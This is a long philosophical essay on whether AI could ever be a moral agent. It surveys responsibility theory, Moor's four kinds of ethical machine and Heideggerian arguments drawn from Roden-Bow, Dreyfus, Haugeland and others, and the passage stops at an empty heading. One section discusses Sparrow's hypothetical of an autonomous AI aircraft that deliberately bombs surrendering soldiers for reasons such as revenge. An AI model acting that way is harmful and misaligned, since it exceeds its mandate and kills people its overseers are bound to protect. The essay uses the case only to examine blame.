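# Can artificial intelligence be a moral agent? The Heideggerian argument that it cannot

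## Moral agency and the argument in outline

A moral agent is a being that can act rightly or wrongly and that others can hold responsible for what it does. Normal adult humans are the standard example. Some philosophers who draw on Martin Heidegger (1889–1976), the German author of *Being and Time*, argue that no machine can ever be a moral agent, because only a being that exists in the way humans do can be morally responsible. The opposing view is that machines are steadily approaching human intelligence and may eventually become moral agents.

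A moral patient is a being that others can wrong, whether or not it can do wrong itself. Anyone who neglects an infant wrongs it, for example, but nobody thinks the infant does wrong by screaming through the night or pulling a lamp off a table. A dog is in much the same position. Kicking it for fun wrongs it. If it bites someone, its owner may train it, muzzle it or fence it in, but nobody asks the dog to justify itself.

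Some writers use "agent" and "patient" more loosely. *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), a Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry that Merel Noorman revised in 2023, defines the agent as whoever performs an action and the patient as the person, group or thing the action affects. Noorman mentions authors who want to rethink what people might owe to robots, but she sets them aside because their debate tends not to address who is responsible for what. That seems right, because even if a robot were a patient that people could wrong, it would not follow that the robot is capable of wrongdoing.

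### What responsibility requires

Causing a harm is different from being answerable for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, by Matthew Talbert, gives the example of someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion they had no reason to expect. That person caused the explosion, but whether anyone may blame them for it is a separate question. A young child could cause the same explosion and not even be a candidate for blame.

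Responsibility requires more than causation, and two of the usual further conditions go back to Aristotle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that an action is open to praise or blame only if it originates in the agent without external compulsion (the control condition) and the agent is aware of what they are doing or bringing about (the knowledge condition). Philosophers still dispute how much awareness this requires. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* describes several possibilities: the agent may have to be aware that the act is wrong all things considered, may need only to believe that it has the features that make it wrong, or may need only the capacity to notice those features.

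Many philosophers add a capacity to respond to reasons. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza worked out the most influential version in *Responsibility and Control* (1998). They point out that a person under hypnosis would behave the same way whatever reasons there were to do something else, and so is not to blame for the behaviour. On their account, a responsible agent must recognise reasons in an intelligible pattern, but need not recognise every good reason. Someone who accepts one reason as sufficient must also accept a stronger one, so a driver who would stop for one injured stranger but not for five does not qualify. Some of the reasons the agent recognises must also be moral.

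Noorman's own list has free choice in this place, meaning that nobody is responsible for an act that outside forces completely determined. The two lists are closer than they look, because Fischer and Ravizza are trying to say what kind of control responsibility needs without requiring that the agent could have done otherwise. The choice between them matters for machines. If determinism is true, something similar to "it only did what its program and its inputs made it do" holds of everybody, so that excuse does not by itself distinguish computers from people.

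*Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (2023), which offers a formal definition of responsibility for software, sets a very low bar for control. It counts any action that results from the correct operation of a system's program as under the system's control. This is a sensible simplification for a formal model, but it would be generous as an account of what makes blame fitting. Even a pocket calculator has control in this sense, so whether blame is fitting would depend almost entirely on the other conditions for responsibility.

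Another distinction, between excuses and exemptions, comes from P. F. Strawson's 1962 essay "Freedom and Resentment", though the philosopher Gary Watson supplied the terms. Someone who treads on your foot by accident has an *excuse*, because they are still the sort of being who owes you regard and they did not withhold it. A small child has an *exemption*, because nobody can reasonably demand better of it. Strawson thought that people take an "objective attitude" towards exempt beings and look for ways to manage, handle, cure or train them. An autonomous machine might have an excuse on a particular occasion, such as bad sensor data, but the philosophical dispute is about whether every machine is permanently exempt.

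Watson also distinguished two senses of "responsible". An act can be attributable to someone in the sense that it shows what they value. Holding them accountable also involves demanding certain conduct and responding adversely when they fall short, which raises questions of fairness. The Heideggerian argument concerns *full moral agency*, which is agency that makes praise, blame and demands for justification fitting. *Functional moral agency* means only reliably behaving as morality requires, whatever produces the behaviour.

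### Moor's four kinds of ethical machine

James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College, drew up the best-known scale from one to the other. He presented it to philosophers in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (2007) and to general readers in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009).

- An ethical impact agent is anything whose actions have good or bad consequences, whether or not anybody intended them. A digital watch qualifies if it gets its owner to appointments on time. So do the robot jockeys that reduced the exploitation of children in Qatar's camel races.
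- An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations in its design, usually to do with safety or security. Moor's examples are the cockpit alarm that warns pilots of the ground or of another plane, and the cash machine that checks the balance and pays out the right amount. There are bad ones too, such as a home computer that a virus has turned into a source of spam.
- An explicit ethical agent can identify and process ethical information about a variety of situations, and can work out a reasonable resolution when principles conflict. For illustration Moor had to go to fiction, to Isaac Asimov's robots, which consult three laws before they act.
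- A full ethical agent can also make ethical judgements across a wide range of situations and often justify them, but what sets it apart is a group of metaphysical features: consciousness, intentionality (having mental states that are about something) and free will.

A machine can belong to several kinds at once, and Moor allowed that the difference between implicit and explicit agents may sometimes be only a matter of degree. The last step up the scale looks different because it adds features that a machine might lack however well it behaved.

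Moor advised building explicit agents and leaving full ones to speculation. He argued that a chess program plays well without consciousness or free will because it gets the information it needs and processes it well, and he saw no reason why ethics should be different. He proposed assessing a robot's competence in ethics much as people assess each other's, above all by asking for its justifications and seeing whether they compare well with those of a good human judge. If a robot that falls short of full agency misbehaves, its owners can take what Strawson called the objective attitude toward it, holding it causally responsible and repairing it.

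The chess comparison supports the claim that a machine could be a functional moral agent. It gives little support to the claim that a machine could be a full moral agent, because nobody resents a chess program for playing a terrible move. Moor didn't use the comparison to argue for full moral agency.

Moor rather generously described explicit agents as acting *from* ethics and not merely in accordance with it, which suggests more than good behaviour. In the 2007 version he qualified this, saying that such an agent has general principles "or at least" acts as if it had them. Explicit agency can therefore still be defined by how an agent functions.

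In *The Bright Line of Ethical Agency*, Wandmacher (2016) discusses two arguments that Moor distinguished for drawing a sharp line between full ethical agents and the rest. The first is that only full ethical agents are agents at all, so it is a mistake to call a cash machine an "implicit ethical agent". The second is that no machine could have the features that ethical agency requires. Wandmacher defends the first, while the Heideggerian argument is mainly of the second kind.

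### Present systems and possible machines

People often confuse the question of whether any existing system is a moral agent with the question of whether any machine could be one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on computing, most philosophers agree that current computers are not moral agents, if being one means that others could hold them morally responsible. The same entry reports no definitive argument either way about future systems.

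*Artificial intelligence as a moral agent* (Czyszczoń, 2025) applies Moor's scale to current AI and finds that most of it is better understood as implicit than as explicit, and that full agents remain hypothetical. Its reason is that developers hard-code moral behaviour as safety constraints. That describes a collision-avoidance system better than a language model, which can discuss a dilemma it has never met and offer reasons on both sides, whatever those reasons are worth. The line between implicit and explicit may therefore already be an outdated description of what the best systems do, though nothing has changed about full agency.

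We can learn whether present systems are moral agents by examining them. The claim that no machine could *ever* be one needs an argument about what moral agency is and what a machine is. A long record of disappointing machines would not establish that claim, and an impressive new machine might not refute it. One can be confident about present systems without making the broader claim. The philosopher Robert Sparrow believes that machines will never meet the conditions for responsibility, but he declines to argue for that. He rests his case on the enormous gap between those conditions and any system that existed or was planned when he wrote.

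### The surrender case

The arguments in this debate are easiest to test against an example from Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007). An aircraft directed by a sophisticated AI deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly indicated that they want to surrender, and who pose no immediate threat to anyone. Sparrow stipulates that the aircraft made the decision with full knowledge of the situation and the likely consequences. There was no targeting error or confusion in its orders.

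It also had reasons. Sparrow suggests that it may have calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden, meant to frighten the enemy troops looking on, been testing its weapons, or wanted revenge for robot comrades recently destroyed in battle. None of these reasons would justify the bombing, and a human pilot who did the same would immediately be charged with a war crime. Sparrow uses the case to argue that there may be nobody who can fairly be blamed.

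The stipulations rule out the excuses that the aircraft acted in ignorance or because of a fault or a garbled order. (*Twenty seconds to comply* (Sparrow, 2015) returns to the battlefield, but the problem there is whether a weapon can recognise a surrender at all. In the 2007 case, the aircraft recognises the surrender and bombs anyway.) The remaining question is whether the aircraft is exempt because it is not the kind of thing of which anyone can demand better.

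People normally use "deliberately", "knowledge" and "reasons" of each other, and these words can be taken in two ways when applied to the aircraft. Taken functionally, they mean that the aircraft has some internal states that carry accurate information about the soldiers and others that work like goals, and that its behaviour depends on both. Taken literally, they mean that the aircraft knew and decided in the same sense as a pilot does. Sparrow puts inverted commas around the "desires", "beliefs" and "values" of such machines. A Heideggerian can accept the whole functional description and deny the literal one, so the story makes clear what each side has to explain but can't settle by itself whether the aircraft is a moral agent.

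### Roden-Bow's argument

Lethal autonomous weapons are also the subject of Roden-Bow (2023), in *Killer Robots and Inauthenticity*, which raises two Heideggerian objections to them: that an artificial system cannot be a moral agent, and that the deaths it causes would be inauthentic. Only the first is about agency. Ashley Roden-Bow makes the case for it in about two pages, leaning on the American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, whose *What Computers Can't Do* used Heidegger to criticise the AI research of its day. Set out in steps, it goes like this:

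1. A person exists only as being-in-the-world, already involved with a meaningful world, and as being-with, alongside others who exist in the same way.
2. A machine cannot reproduce this, because (as Dreyfus argued) its builders have to treat the everyday background of human life as one more object, with features selected in advance.
3. So even a perfected autonomous weapon will lack self-awareness.
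4. So it cannot be a moral agent.

If these steps hold, they apply to care robots and chatbots as well as weapons. They also rule out both praise and blame, so an aircraft that spared every surrendering soldier would deserve no credit, just as Sparrow's aircraft would deserve no condemnation.

The argument needs two assumptions that Roden-Bow doesn't state. The third step follows from the second only if self-awareness depends on being-in-the-world, and the conclusion follows from the third only if moral agency depends on self-awareness. He is careful, though, to make the argument conditional, saying that *if* Heidegger is right about human existence and *if* Dreyfus is right that its complexities are impossible to replicate, then "we can assume" the rest. He doesn't define "self-awareness", and his closest explanation is a comparison with the self-aware machines of *Terminator* and *Blade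 Runner*.

Roden-Bow considers the objection that AI is coming closer to mimicking human intelligence, so further advances might remove whatever now separates an autonomous weapon from a human soldier. He replies by returning to Dreyfus, who insisted that researchers confident they could build human-like reasoning had not reckoned with the complexity of everyday life or with common sense. Roden-Bow grants that these writings are old but thinks they still help.

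How much they help depends on what Dreyfus showed. If his point was about what machines can *do*, the performance of newer machines is evidence for or against it. If it was about how a machine *exists*, no performance could refute it, but the failures of early AI can't support it either.

Roden-Bow also rejects the weaker claim that an autonomous weapon is a limited agent, like a child or an animal, partly self-directed but not responsible as an adult is. He replies that the comparison would provoke the same revulsion people feel at child soldiers, and that children and animals have rights that limit what anyone may put them through. He also denies that the weapon is even partly self-directed, because however much it learns, human beings supplied its initial algorithms, which are a "technological first cause". This last reply does not depend on Heidegger, so someone who rejected all four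 steps could still accept it.

A critic can dispute any of the steps. Heidegger's description of existence (1) may be true of people without ruling out other kinds of agent. The claim that machines cannot reproduce it (2) rests on a criticism of programs whose builders chose the relevant features by hand, and may not apply to systems that learn. The conclusion (4) depends on a link between self-awareness and responsibility that several rival accounts of agency reject. The inference to a lack of self-awareness (3) is probably the most open to dispute, because Roden-Bow gives no separate argument for it, and a being might conceivably be aware of itself without sharing in the human world.

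## Heidegger's account of human existence

The first step of Roden-Bow's argument, that a person exists only as being-in-the-world and being-with, comes from Heidegger's *Being and Time* (1927). Heidegger wrote the book to find out what it means for anything to be, not to offer a theory of persons. He gave so much attention to human existence because it already involves an understanding of being, as the American philosopher John Haugeland explains in *Late Papers on Heidegger*. Heidegger's thinking later changed direction, a shift that was probably in progress by 1930 according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Martin Heidegger*, but the argument about machines relies on the earlier book.

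### A being whose existence is an issue for it

Heidegger calls the kind of being we are *Dasein*, an everyday German word for existence. *Being and Time* introduces Dasein as an entity that does not merely occur among other entities, because its own being is an issue for it. For example, a farmer deciding whether to carry on after a third bad harvest is deciding who to be, and no fact she could look up about herself will settle it for her. Even if she just keeps ploughing without thinking about it, she has taken up one way of living and let others go. Heidegger held that people's existence is an issue for them even while they are running away from it.

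It follows, according to Heidegger, that Dasein's characteristics are possible ways for it to be, not properties of the sort a table has. A table doesn't have to do anything to be a metre wide, but being a teacher is something a person has to keep up, can do badly and can abandon.

Each person's existence is also their own, a feature Heidegger called "mineness". This is why we have to use personal pronouns for Dasein and say "I am" or "you are". Heidegger held that a table can't even be indifferent to its own being, because indifference is an attitude and a table can't have one. He called the being of mere things "presence-at-hand" and reserved the word "existence" for Dasein.

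### Equipment and the world

Most of what people deal with all day is equipment, which Heidegger distinguished from both people and mere things. His example is a hammer. He thought that the less a carpenter stares at her hammer and the more she simply uses it, the better she grasps what it is. He called the being of equipment in use "readiness-to-hand". While the carpenter hammers, a kind of practical sight guides her grip and swing. If the head comes loose, she stops and sees a wooden shaft with a lump of iron on it. She can now weigh and measure it, but someone who had never built anything could not learn from those measurements what a hammer is.

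A hammer is a hammer only in relation to other things, such as nails, boards and something to build. In Heidegger's example, the hammer is for hammering, hammering is for making something fast, and making it fast is for protection against bad weather. The protection is for the sake of sheltering someone, and the series ends there because shelter belongs to a way that somebody can live. He called such an endpoint a "for-the-sake-of-which". Higgins (2021), in *Inside the Canny Valley*, repeats a more modern example from the philosopher Michael Wheeler, in which an academic uses a laptop in an office to produce a paper, all for the sake of being an academic. Tools therefore make sense only in relation to something that somebody is trying to be.

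Heidegger's "world" is this whole network of connections. Haugeland (1982), in *Heidegger on Being a Person*, compares it to what people mean by "the business world", as opposed to the planet. Being in a world in this sense means knowing one's way around it and having something to do there. A security camera on the workshop ceiling has a clear view of every tool, but its position alone doesn't put it in the carpenter's world.

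### Other people and the "they"

The carpenter's world includes other people even when she works alone, because somebody made the hammer and somebody will live in the house. In *Do AIs Have Dasein?*, Resto Quiñones gives the example of a shoe owner who is "with" the shoemaker, although the two may never have met. Being-with does not require people to share a room, see or hear each other, or interact.

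Heidegger adds that "others" are for the most part the people from whom one does not distinguish oneself, rather than everyone except me. Gorner (2012), in *Being-with*, points out that if this is right, the old philosophical problem of how anyone knows that other people have minds is a pseudo-problem, because nobody starts out alone and then infers that other people exist.

People do many things because that is what one does, such as queuing, holding a fork a certain way and finding certain films moving. Heidegger calls this anonymous authority *das Man*, translated as "the they" or "the anyone", and he often sounds contemptuous of it. Gerhard Thonhauser, in an *Introduction* to a volume on the subject, reports that some interpreters take it as the best description of human social life and others as a critique of modern mass society. He thinks it is both, because shared norms make action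 possible and also encourage people to conform. Hass, in *Dasein and Others*, objects that being-with and the "they" leave out much of life with other people, and he proposes a further structure, "being-questioned". This matters for moral agency, since holding someone responsible often starts with asking them what they thought they were doing.

### Mood, understanding and care

For Heidegger, moods are how things come to matter to people in the first place, rather than private feelings added to neutral facts. A frightened person hears a noise on the stairs as threatening from the start, without first registering a neutral noise and then deciding that it is a threat. Thomson (2025), in *Heidegger on Technology's Danger and Promise in the Age of AI*, explains Heidegger's distinction between fear, which has an object such as an approaching bear, and anxiety, which ultimately has none. In anxiety,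 a person stops feeling at home in a world that used to be familiar.

People don't choose their moods, their parents, their first language or the century they live in. By the time they can ask who they want to be, they have already inherited an idea of what a person is and which lives are worth having. Heidegger called this "thrownness".

Heidegger's account also includes understanding. Haugeland emphasises the sense in which understanding something is being able to manage it, so the person who really understands racing cars is the one who can make them go fast. Heidegger didn't primarily mean having correct beliefs. Understanding oneself is then knowing how to be oneself, and every other skill is part of it, because someone who can tune a racing car also knows how to be a mechanic. People make sense of what they are doing now through what they could go on to be. Heidegger called this directedness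 at the future "projection", though it needn't involve a plan.

Heidegger used "care" to name the unity of three features of Dasein: it is already in a situation it did not choose, ahead of itself in the possibilities it is pursuing, and busy with the things around it. Suppose a nurse is halfway through a night shift. She trained years ago in the country where she happened to be born, she has some idea of the kind of nurse she is trying to be, and a patient's drip is running low. The drip is urgent *to her* because of her past and the kind of nurse she is trying to be. Someone who knew only the fluid level would not understand why it is urgent. Care in this sense has nothing to do with kindness, and a bored or cruel nurse would have the same structure.

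### What this means for machines

An engineer can describe a robot as a physical object, by its mass, its chips and the numbers it has learned, or as equipment, by what it is for. Improving the robot would give it better properties and more purposes. But on Heidegger's account, adding these to either description would never turn it into a description of a being that exists by understanding itself, because existing in that way is not a further property. This is why new capabilities need not persuade a Heideggerian that a robot is such a being.

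This distinction doesn't by itself settle whether a machine is Dasein. People can also be described as objects, since they have masses and neurons. A surgeon can correctly treat a patient's knee as an object with properties, and the patient is still Dasein. The fact that somebody built the machine for a purpose doesn't settle much either. Couples have had children in order to have someone to inherit the farm, and those children are not tools. To deny that a machine could be Dasein, a Heideggerian needs a further reason to think that describing it as an object or a tool leaves nothing out.

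### Imitation

Resto Quiñones looks for that reason in being-with, drawing on the French theorist René Girard. Girard's example is the gospel story of Peter's denial. Peter sits down with strangers around a courtyard fire, crouching and stretching out his hands as they do. When a servant girl says that he was with Jesus, he denies it, as any of them would. Girard concluded that being with others essentially involves imitating them.

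Resto Quiñones then argues that imitation requires truth in Heidegger's sense, which is more than a match between a statement and the facts. A thing has to be "unconcealed" to someone, meaning that they can take a practical stance toward it and use it properly. He says machines cannot take such a stance and that nothing is unconcealed to them. He concludes that they cannot imitate, so they cannot be with others and therefore cannot be Dasein.

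The argument depends on the claim that nothing can be unconcealed to a machine. He supports this by saying that it would be like trying to surprise a rock. Nothing seems to be unconcealed to a rock, but the argument was supposed to establish that an AI system is like a rock in this respect. He also explains a practical stance as one that involves acting in ways that are meaningful "to Dasein". If this means that only Dasein can act in such ways, he has assumed that machines are not Dasein in order to prove it. Girard's account of imitation doesn't help, because a being to which nothing was unconcealed would not be Dasein whether or not it could imitate anyone.

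The connection between being-with and imitation is also shaky. The owner of the shoes is with the shoemaker but does not imitate her. In Girard's example, Peter's Galilean accent gives him away and he never becomes one of the people at the fire, yet he is no less Dasein for that. One could reply that everybody must imitate somebody at some point, which is plausible as a description of growing up. But a system trained on vast amounts of human writing looks like a very successful imitator. Resto Quiñones has to go back to the claim about unconcealment to say that it doesn't imitate in the relevant sense.

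He considers the objection that a conscious AI would be open to truth. He doubts that there will be one, and remarks that his reflection in a mirror behaves like him without being conscious. Even a conscious AI, he adds, might not interact with things in meaningful ways, such as answering a request with irony or judging a joke to be funny. But if human-like behaviour is no evidence of an inner life, as he suggests with the mirror, it is odd to argue that an AI is not Dasein because it may fail to get jokes. He also says only that it is "far from obvious" that a conscious AI could do such things, which is a much weaker claim than that it could not.

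### Recognition

Higgins avoids this circle by supposing that engineers have built an artificial person whose thinking and behaviour match a human's completely. He argues that it would still be excluded from human existence.

He starts from Hegel's idea of recognition, that people become conscious of themselves by recognising others who recognise them in return. He takes from Heidegger the idea that the things people act for the sake of are social. A teacher, for instance, works within shared expectations about what teachers do, and even an eccentric teacher is eccentric relative to those expectations. He takes from Jean-Paul Sartre the idea that anyone who chooses how to live also helps set the range of what a human being can do. Whenever people recognise each other, they maintain common norms of being human.

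Higgins thinks the machine stays outside because people know it is artificial, and so question things they would take for granted in each other. If it has an unusual opinion or makes a mistake, they attribute this to how it was made, whereas in a neighbour they would see ordinary human variety.

This is believable as psychology, but as an argument about what the machine *is*, it has strange results, because the obstacle would disappear if nobody found out it was a machine. Higgins compares the attitude to racism, sexism and xenophobia, and expects that the bias against artificial beings will probably subside in time. But people do not become less human when another group refuses to recognise them. If recognition made people human, it would be hard to say what the prejudiced group had got wrong.

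Higgins also says that the human domain excludes AI "by definition", because recognition among humans develops organically. But including "organic" in the definition settles whether AI belongs to that domain before any machine has been examined. He draws the boundary so tightly that he suggests someone who could naturally run a hundred metres in five seconds would be at the edge of the human, if not beyond it. Yet a person that fast could still break a promise, so a machine might be a moral agent even if Higgins is right that it would fall outside the human in his sense.

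### Schein-Dasein

In *Looks Like a Human, Acts Like a Human*, Koskinen, Westerstrand and Naskali (2024) propose adding a fourth mode of being to presence-at-hand, readiness-to-hand and Dasein. They call it *Schein-Dasein*, or "looking-like-Dasein", and apply it to systems such as ChatGPT, because people experience a chatbot differently from a hammer. It may come across as a witty conversationalist, a therapist or even a romantic partner. They worry that people surrounded by such systems will no longer be sure that they are living among other self-conscious beings.

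The hammer is a poor model for a chatbot, and the new term, Schein-Dasein, describes well how chatbots strike people. But using the term presupposes that the appearance is false, so it can't show this. Koskinen and colleagues also hold that only the person themselves can understand their own Dasein, from the inside. If so, nobody could establish from the outside that a chatbot lacks Dasein, or that another person has it. Heidegger's account of being-with offers an answer in the case of other people, since people encounter each other as fellows from the start and don't have to infer that others have Dasein. But if chatbots appear to some users as friends or partners, those users encounter them in much the same way, and one would need to explain why they are mistaken. Koskinen and colleagues end by asking when, if ever, Schein-Dasein becomes Dasein, and leave the question open.

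### Does Dasein have to be human?

Heidegger plainly had people in mind. When he introduces the word "Dasein" in *Being and Time*, he says that the entity is "man himself". But on the same page he denies that one can define Dasein's essence by saying *what* it is, as one might define an oak. He also denies elsewhere that Dasein is ever an instance of a genus of things, and he spends a whole section distinguishing his analysis from anthropology, psychology and biology. "Man himself" can therefore be read as pointing to the examples he had, much as every poet anyone has met is human, although belonging to a particular species is not part of what it is to be a poet.

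Haugeland goes much further in his 1982 paper. He imagines a community of conformists, creatures who copy their neighbours and censure any who behave differently. He assumes nothing else about them, not even that they can think, reason or talk. Under this pressure their behaviour would cluster into norms, roughly as grazing animals cluster into herds, and the norms would outlive the individuals. Norms also give things their roles. An ape could never misuse a stick, but a person who scratches graffiti with a screwdriver is misusing it, because screwdrivers have a proper use.

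For Haugeland, Dasein is this entire pattern of norms, roles and institutions. He accepts that chemistry, Christmas and Cincinnati are all Dasein. An individual person is a *case* of Dasein, as a single game is a case of baseball. He writes that Dasein is "not a species of which we are specimens".

What distinguishes a person from Christmas is accountability, since a community can't maintain norms unless there is somebody to correct. Haugeland illustrates this with beehives. Suppose that stinging any one bee discouraged whatever the other bees in her hive had just been doing. If a bee visited a forbidden flower, neighbouring hives could put a stop to it by stinging her sisters, and the whole hive would learn its lesson. The member of the community that answered for the visit would then be the hive and not the bee. So a member need not be a single organism, let alone a human one. Tools do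 not qualify, because nobody holds a tool to account however badly it performs. (People do swear at printers, but they don't expect the printer to mend its ways.)

Being accountable is still not enough, because a person also has to make one life out of many roles that pull in different directions. A priest who falls in love can drift between church and lover, attending to whichever is more pressing at the time, or he can make up his mind. Haugeland contrasts this with an imaginary chess device that finds a strong move in any position but has no overall sense of trying to win. He says it doesn't really play chess, but he doesn't argue that no device could have such a sense.

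On this reading, a machine would be a case of Dasein if it belonged to a community in which others held it to their norms, it held them and itself to those norms, and it tried to make its roles into one life. Training an AI system provides a little of this, since feedback on its output changes its dispositions, and Haugeland mentions reinforcement as a comparison for how his conformists affect one another. But a system that only received correction would not yet be upholding any norms. Present systems may well fail these demanding conditions, but none of the conditions is biological.

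Haugeland admitted that his interpretation was "non-standard and rather free-wheeling", and parts of Heidegger's text count against it. Heidegger's references to mineness and his use of personal pronouns for Dasein suit individual people much better than a way of life. Haugeland replied that Heidegger almost never uses "Dasein" as a noun for things one can count, though he conceded a few apparent slips.

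Haugeland also changed his view. *Beholdenness to entities and the concept of Dasein* suggests that he came to worry about the implications of his earlier papers. If a community's understanding determines what things are, there seems to be nothing outside that understanding to check it against. He later described Dasein as a way of life that the members of a community share and that embodies an understanding of being, much as a language is a shared way of speaking. Individuals make that understanding their own by taking responsibility for whether it holds up. This sets a higher standard for a machine than the 1982 paper did, but it still places no requirement on what the individual is made of.

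Whether the Heideggerian argument shows that AI cannot be a moral agent therefore depends on what "Dasein" means. If it simply means "human being", then no machine can be Dasein, but neither can a dolphin or an intelligent alien, and we would still need to know why only humans can do wrong. If Dasein is a way of existing, then something that is only a tool cannot be Dasein while it is only a tool. That doesn't show that it could never become Dasein, just as the fact that no bachelor is married doesn't show that a bachelor can never marry. To exclude every possible machine, a Heideggerian has to explain why nothing that people build could ever come to exist in this way. The description of Dasein doesn't contain such an explanation, and Roden-Bow takes his from Dreyfus.

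## Dreyfus's argument about everyday understanding

Hubert Dreyfus took up the subject of AI in the 1960s, while teaching philosophy at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Students from the AI laboratory came to his course on Heidegger and told him they were succeeding where philosophers had failed for two thousand years. He disagreed and made his case at length in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972).

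Dreyfus was arguing against symbolic AI, the main approach of the time. Brey (2001) explains in *Hubert Dreyfus* that its researchers assumed an intelligent system stores information as symbols and manipulates them by explicit rules based on the symbols' form, not their meaning. On this assumption, common sense is a very large stock of facts. Marvin Minsky, who led MIT's AI laboratory, estimated that a machine would need about a hundred thousand "elements of knowledge" to behave sensibly in ordinary situations and perhaps a million for very great intelligence. He suggested that anyone unconvinced multiply these figures by ten.

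Dreyfus thought that storing more facts would not help, because a program with ten million facts still has to find the few that matter at the moment, and extra facts only make the search longer. This is the *relevance problem*. One version of it, the *frame problem*, is how a program can tell which stored facts to revise when something in the world changes, and which to leave alone. *Why Heideggerian AI Failed* (Dreyfus, 2007) gives the example of a teacher who writes "open windows" on the blackboard and takes it for granted that this does nothing to the windows. A program would need some way to ignore the windows and everything else that the writing has not affected.

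### A regress of rules

Dreyfus borrowed an example from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who worked on machine translation. A boy called John is looking for his toy box and finds it: "The box was in the pen." Readers know at once that this is a playpen, because toy boxes don't fit into writing pens. Minsky proposed giving the program enough elementary physics to know this too. Dreyfus replied that if somebody whispered the same sentence in a James Bond film, the pen might well be a writing pen. The usual sizes of boxes and pens haven't changed, but how they affect the sentence's meaning depends on the situation.

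The program therefore needs a way to tell what sort of situation it is dealing with. If it does everything by explicit rules, it must do this by a rule as well, and the trouble starts:

1. A stored fact or rule is useful only if the program applies it in the right circumstances.
2. To do that, the program needs another rule for recognising those circumstances.
3. It must also apply the new rule in the right circumstances, which takes yet another rule, and so on without end.
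4. People do manage to understand each other, so for them the series must end in something other than a rule.
5. It ends because they are already in a situation and have something to do there, which makes one interpretation obvious.

The regress comes from Wittgenstein. In the last step, Dreyfus introduces the *background*, the unstated everyday understanding that lets things show up as relevant. He says that recognising a chair means understanding how it relates to other things and to people, including the shape of their bodies, the custom of having furniture and the fact that everybody gets tired. Nobody consults this understanding before sitting down, and few people could write it all out.

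Dreyfus acknowledged that a computer's regress also ends somewhere. The machines of his day responded to a hole in a punched card without needing a rule to detect it, and their programmers hoped to build everything else out of definite, context-free data of this kind. So the regress doesn't by itself show that a symbolic program must fail. Dreyfus said he also had to show that no amount of such data could add up to a human situation.

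John McCarthy, another founder of AI, treated a situation as the complete state of the world at an instant and used "being at home" as an example. Dreyfus pointed out that a person can be at home while in the backyard, and can be inside a house they own without being at home there, because they haven't moved their furniture in yet. Being at home also depends on owning or renting the place, and no description of ink on paper captures that.

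This is a good argument that "being at home" doesn't mean being in any particular type of physical state, but a weaker one that a machine could never learn to *recognise* from physical signs when somebody is at home, since people also have to learn it from light and sound. In 2007 Dreyfus stressed that all an organism receives from its surroundings is physical energy, and asked how anything could become significant on that basis. In the 1972 book he mostly argues that AI researchers had no reason to assume that their definite data existed, which put the burden of proof on them but didn't show that they were wrong.

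### The birthday party

Minsky later proposed organising the facts by situation. In *A Framework for Representing Knowledge*, he defined a frame as a data structure for a stereotyped situation, such as being in a certain kind of living room or going to a child's birthday party. Someone who meets a new situation selects a frame from memory and changes the details to fit. The birthday frame would contain only the facts that normally matter, for example that guests bring presents and usually buy them in shops.

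The outline of Dreyfus's 1998 lecture *Why Symbolic AI Failed* applies this to a story from the AI researcher Eugene Charniak. It is Jack's birthday, and Penny and Janet go to the shop for presents. Janet decides on a kite. Penny tells her not to, because Jack has a kite and will make her take it back. The frame supplies some of what the story leaves out, such as that the kite would be a present for Jack. But the frame does not settle which kite "it" refers to. The last kite Penny mentioned is the one Jack already has, yet any four-year-old knows that Janet would have to take back the new one.

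Suppose the programmers add the rule that people don't want two things of the same kind. The rule isn't particularly about birthdays, so it is hard to say which frame it belongs in. It is also false, because nobody minds a second dollar bill, marble or cookie. If the programmers list these as exceptions, they then need further exceptions, such as one for a child who already has far too many marbles.

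The program must also choose the right frame. Balloons tied to a garden gate might mean a birthday party, or an estate agent showing buyers round the house. To choose between them, the program needs a frame for recognising birthday parties, and then another to determine when to use that one. In Dreyfus's words, "a system of frames isn't in a situation". Guests arriving at the gate with a present don't have this problem, because they have been thinking about the party all week.

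The example shows only that something other than an explicit rule must end the regress. This might be existing as Dasein, or it might be a trained disposition to respond one way to balloons with presents and another way to balloons with a "For Sale" sign. Dreyfus's own account of common sense is close to the second possibility. He argued that small children learn a great deal about water by splashing about in it, not by studying a theory of it.

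### Robots without models

By the 1980s some AI researchers had come to accept part of Dreyfus's argument. Earlier robots had planned their movements from an internal description of their surroundings, which went out of date whenever anything moved. Rodney Brooks, also at MIT, built robots that had no such description and continually checked their sensors instead. They had nothing to update, and Brooks thought this was how they dealt with the frame problem.

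Dreyfus called the approach an important advance. But the robots responded only to a few fixed features that their sensors could pick up, and Brooks had put off the question of learning. A robot that turns away from every obstacle never has to work out whether this obstacle matters. That is why Dreyfus said that Brooks had "finessed" the frame problem and not solved it. He was scathing about what came next, a humanoid robot called Cog that was supposed to speak and to coordinate its eyes and hands. According to Dreyfus it achieved none of its goals and ended up in a museum. (The philosopher Daniel Dennett, who worked on the project, blamed a lack of graduate students.)

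Philip Agre, a researcher who had read Heidegger, tried to put readiness-to-hand into a program. He and David Chapman wrote Pengi, which plays a computer game where the player and some penguins kick blocks of ice at each other. Pengi represents roles, roughly "the block I could kick now", rather than tracking each block as an object with properties, so different blocks can fill the same role at different times. Dreyfus conceded that Agre had in one way understood Heidegger better than Dreyfus himself had. Dreyfus had thought of the ready-to-hand as a class of objects, equipment, while Agre saw that people respond to possibilities for action. For example, someone hurrying out of a room responds to the chance of going out and barely experiences the door.

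But when a block comes near enough to Pengi's player, a rule determines the response. Agre and Chapman decided in advance everything that could matter in the game, and Pengi never learns that anything else matters. Dreyfus thought a real solution had to explain how experience changes what a person finds relevant the next time. A city's streets, for example, look different to someone who has lived there for years than they did on the first day. The French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty called this feedback between a person and the perceived world the "intentional arc", and neither Brooks's robots nor Pengi had anything like it.

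### Freeman's rabbits

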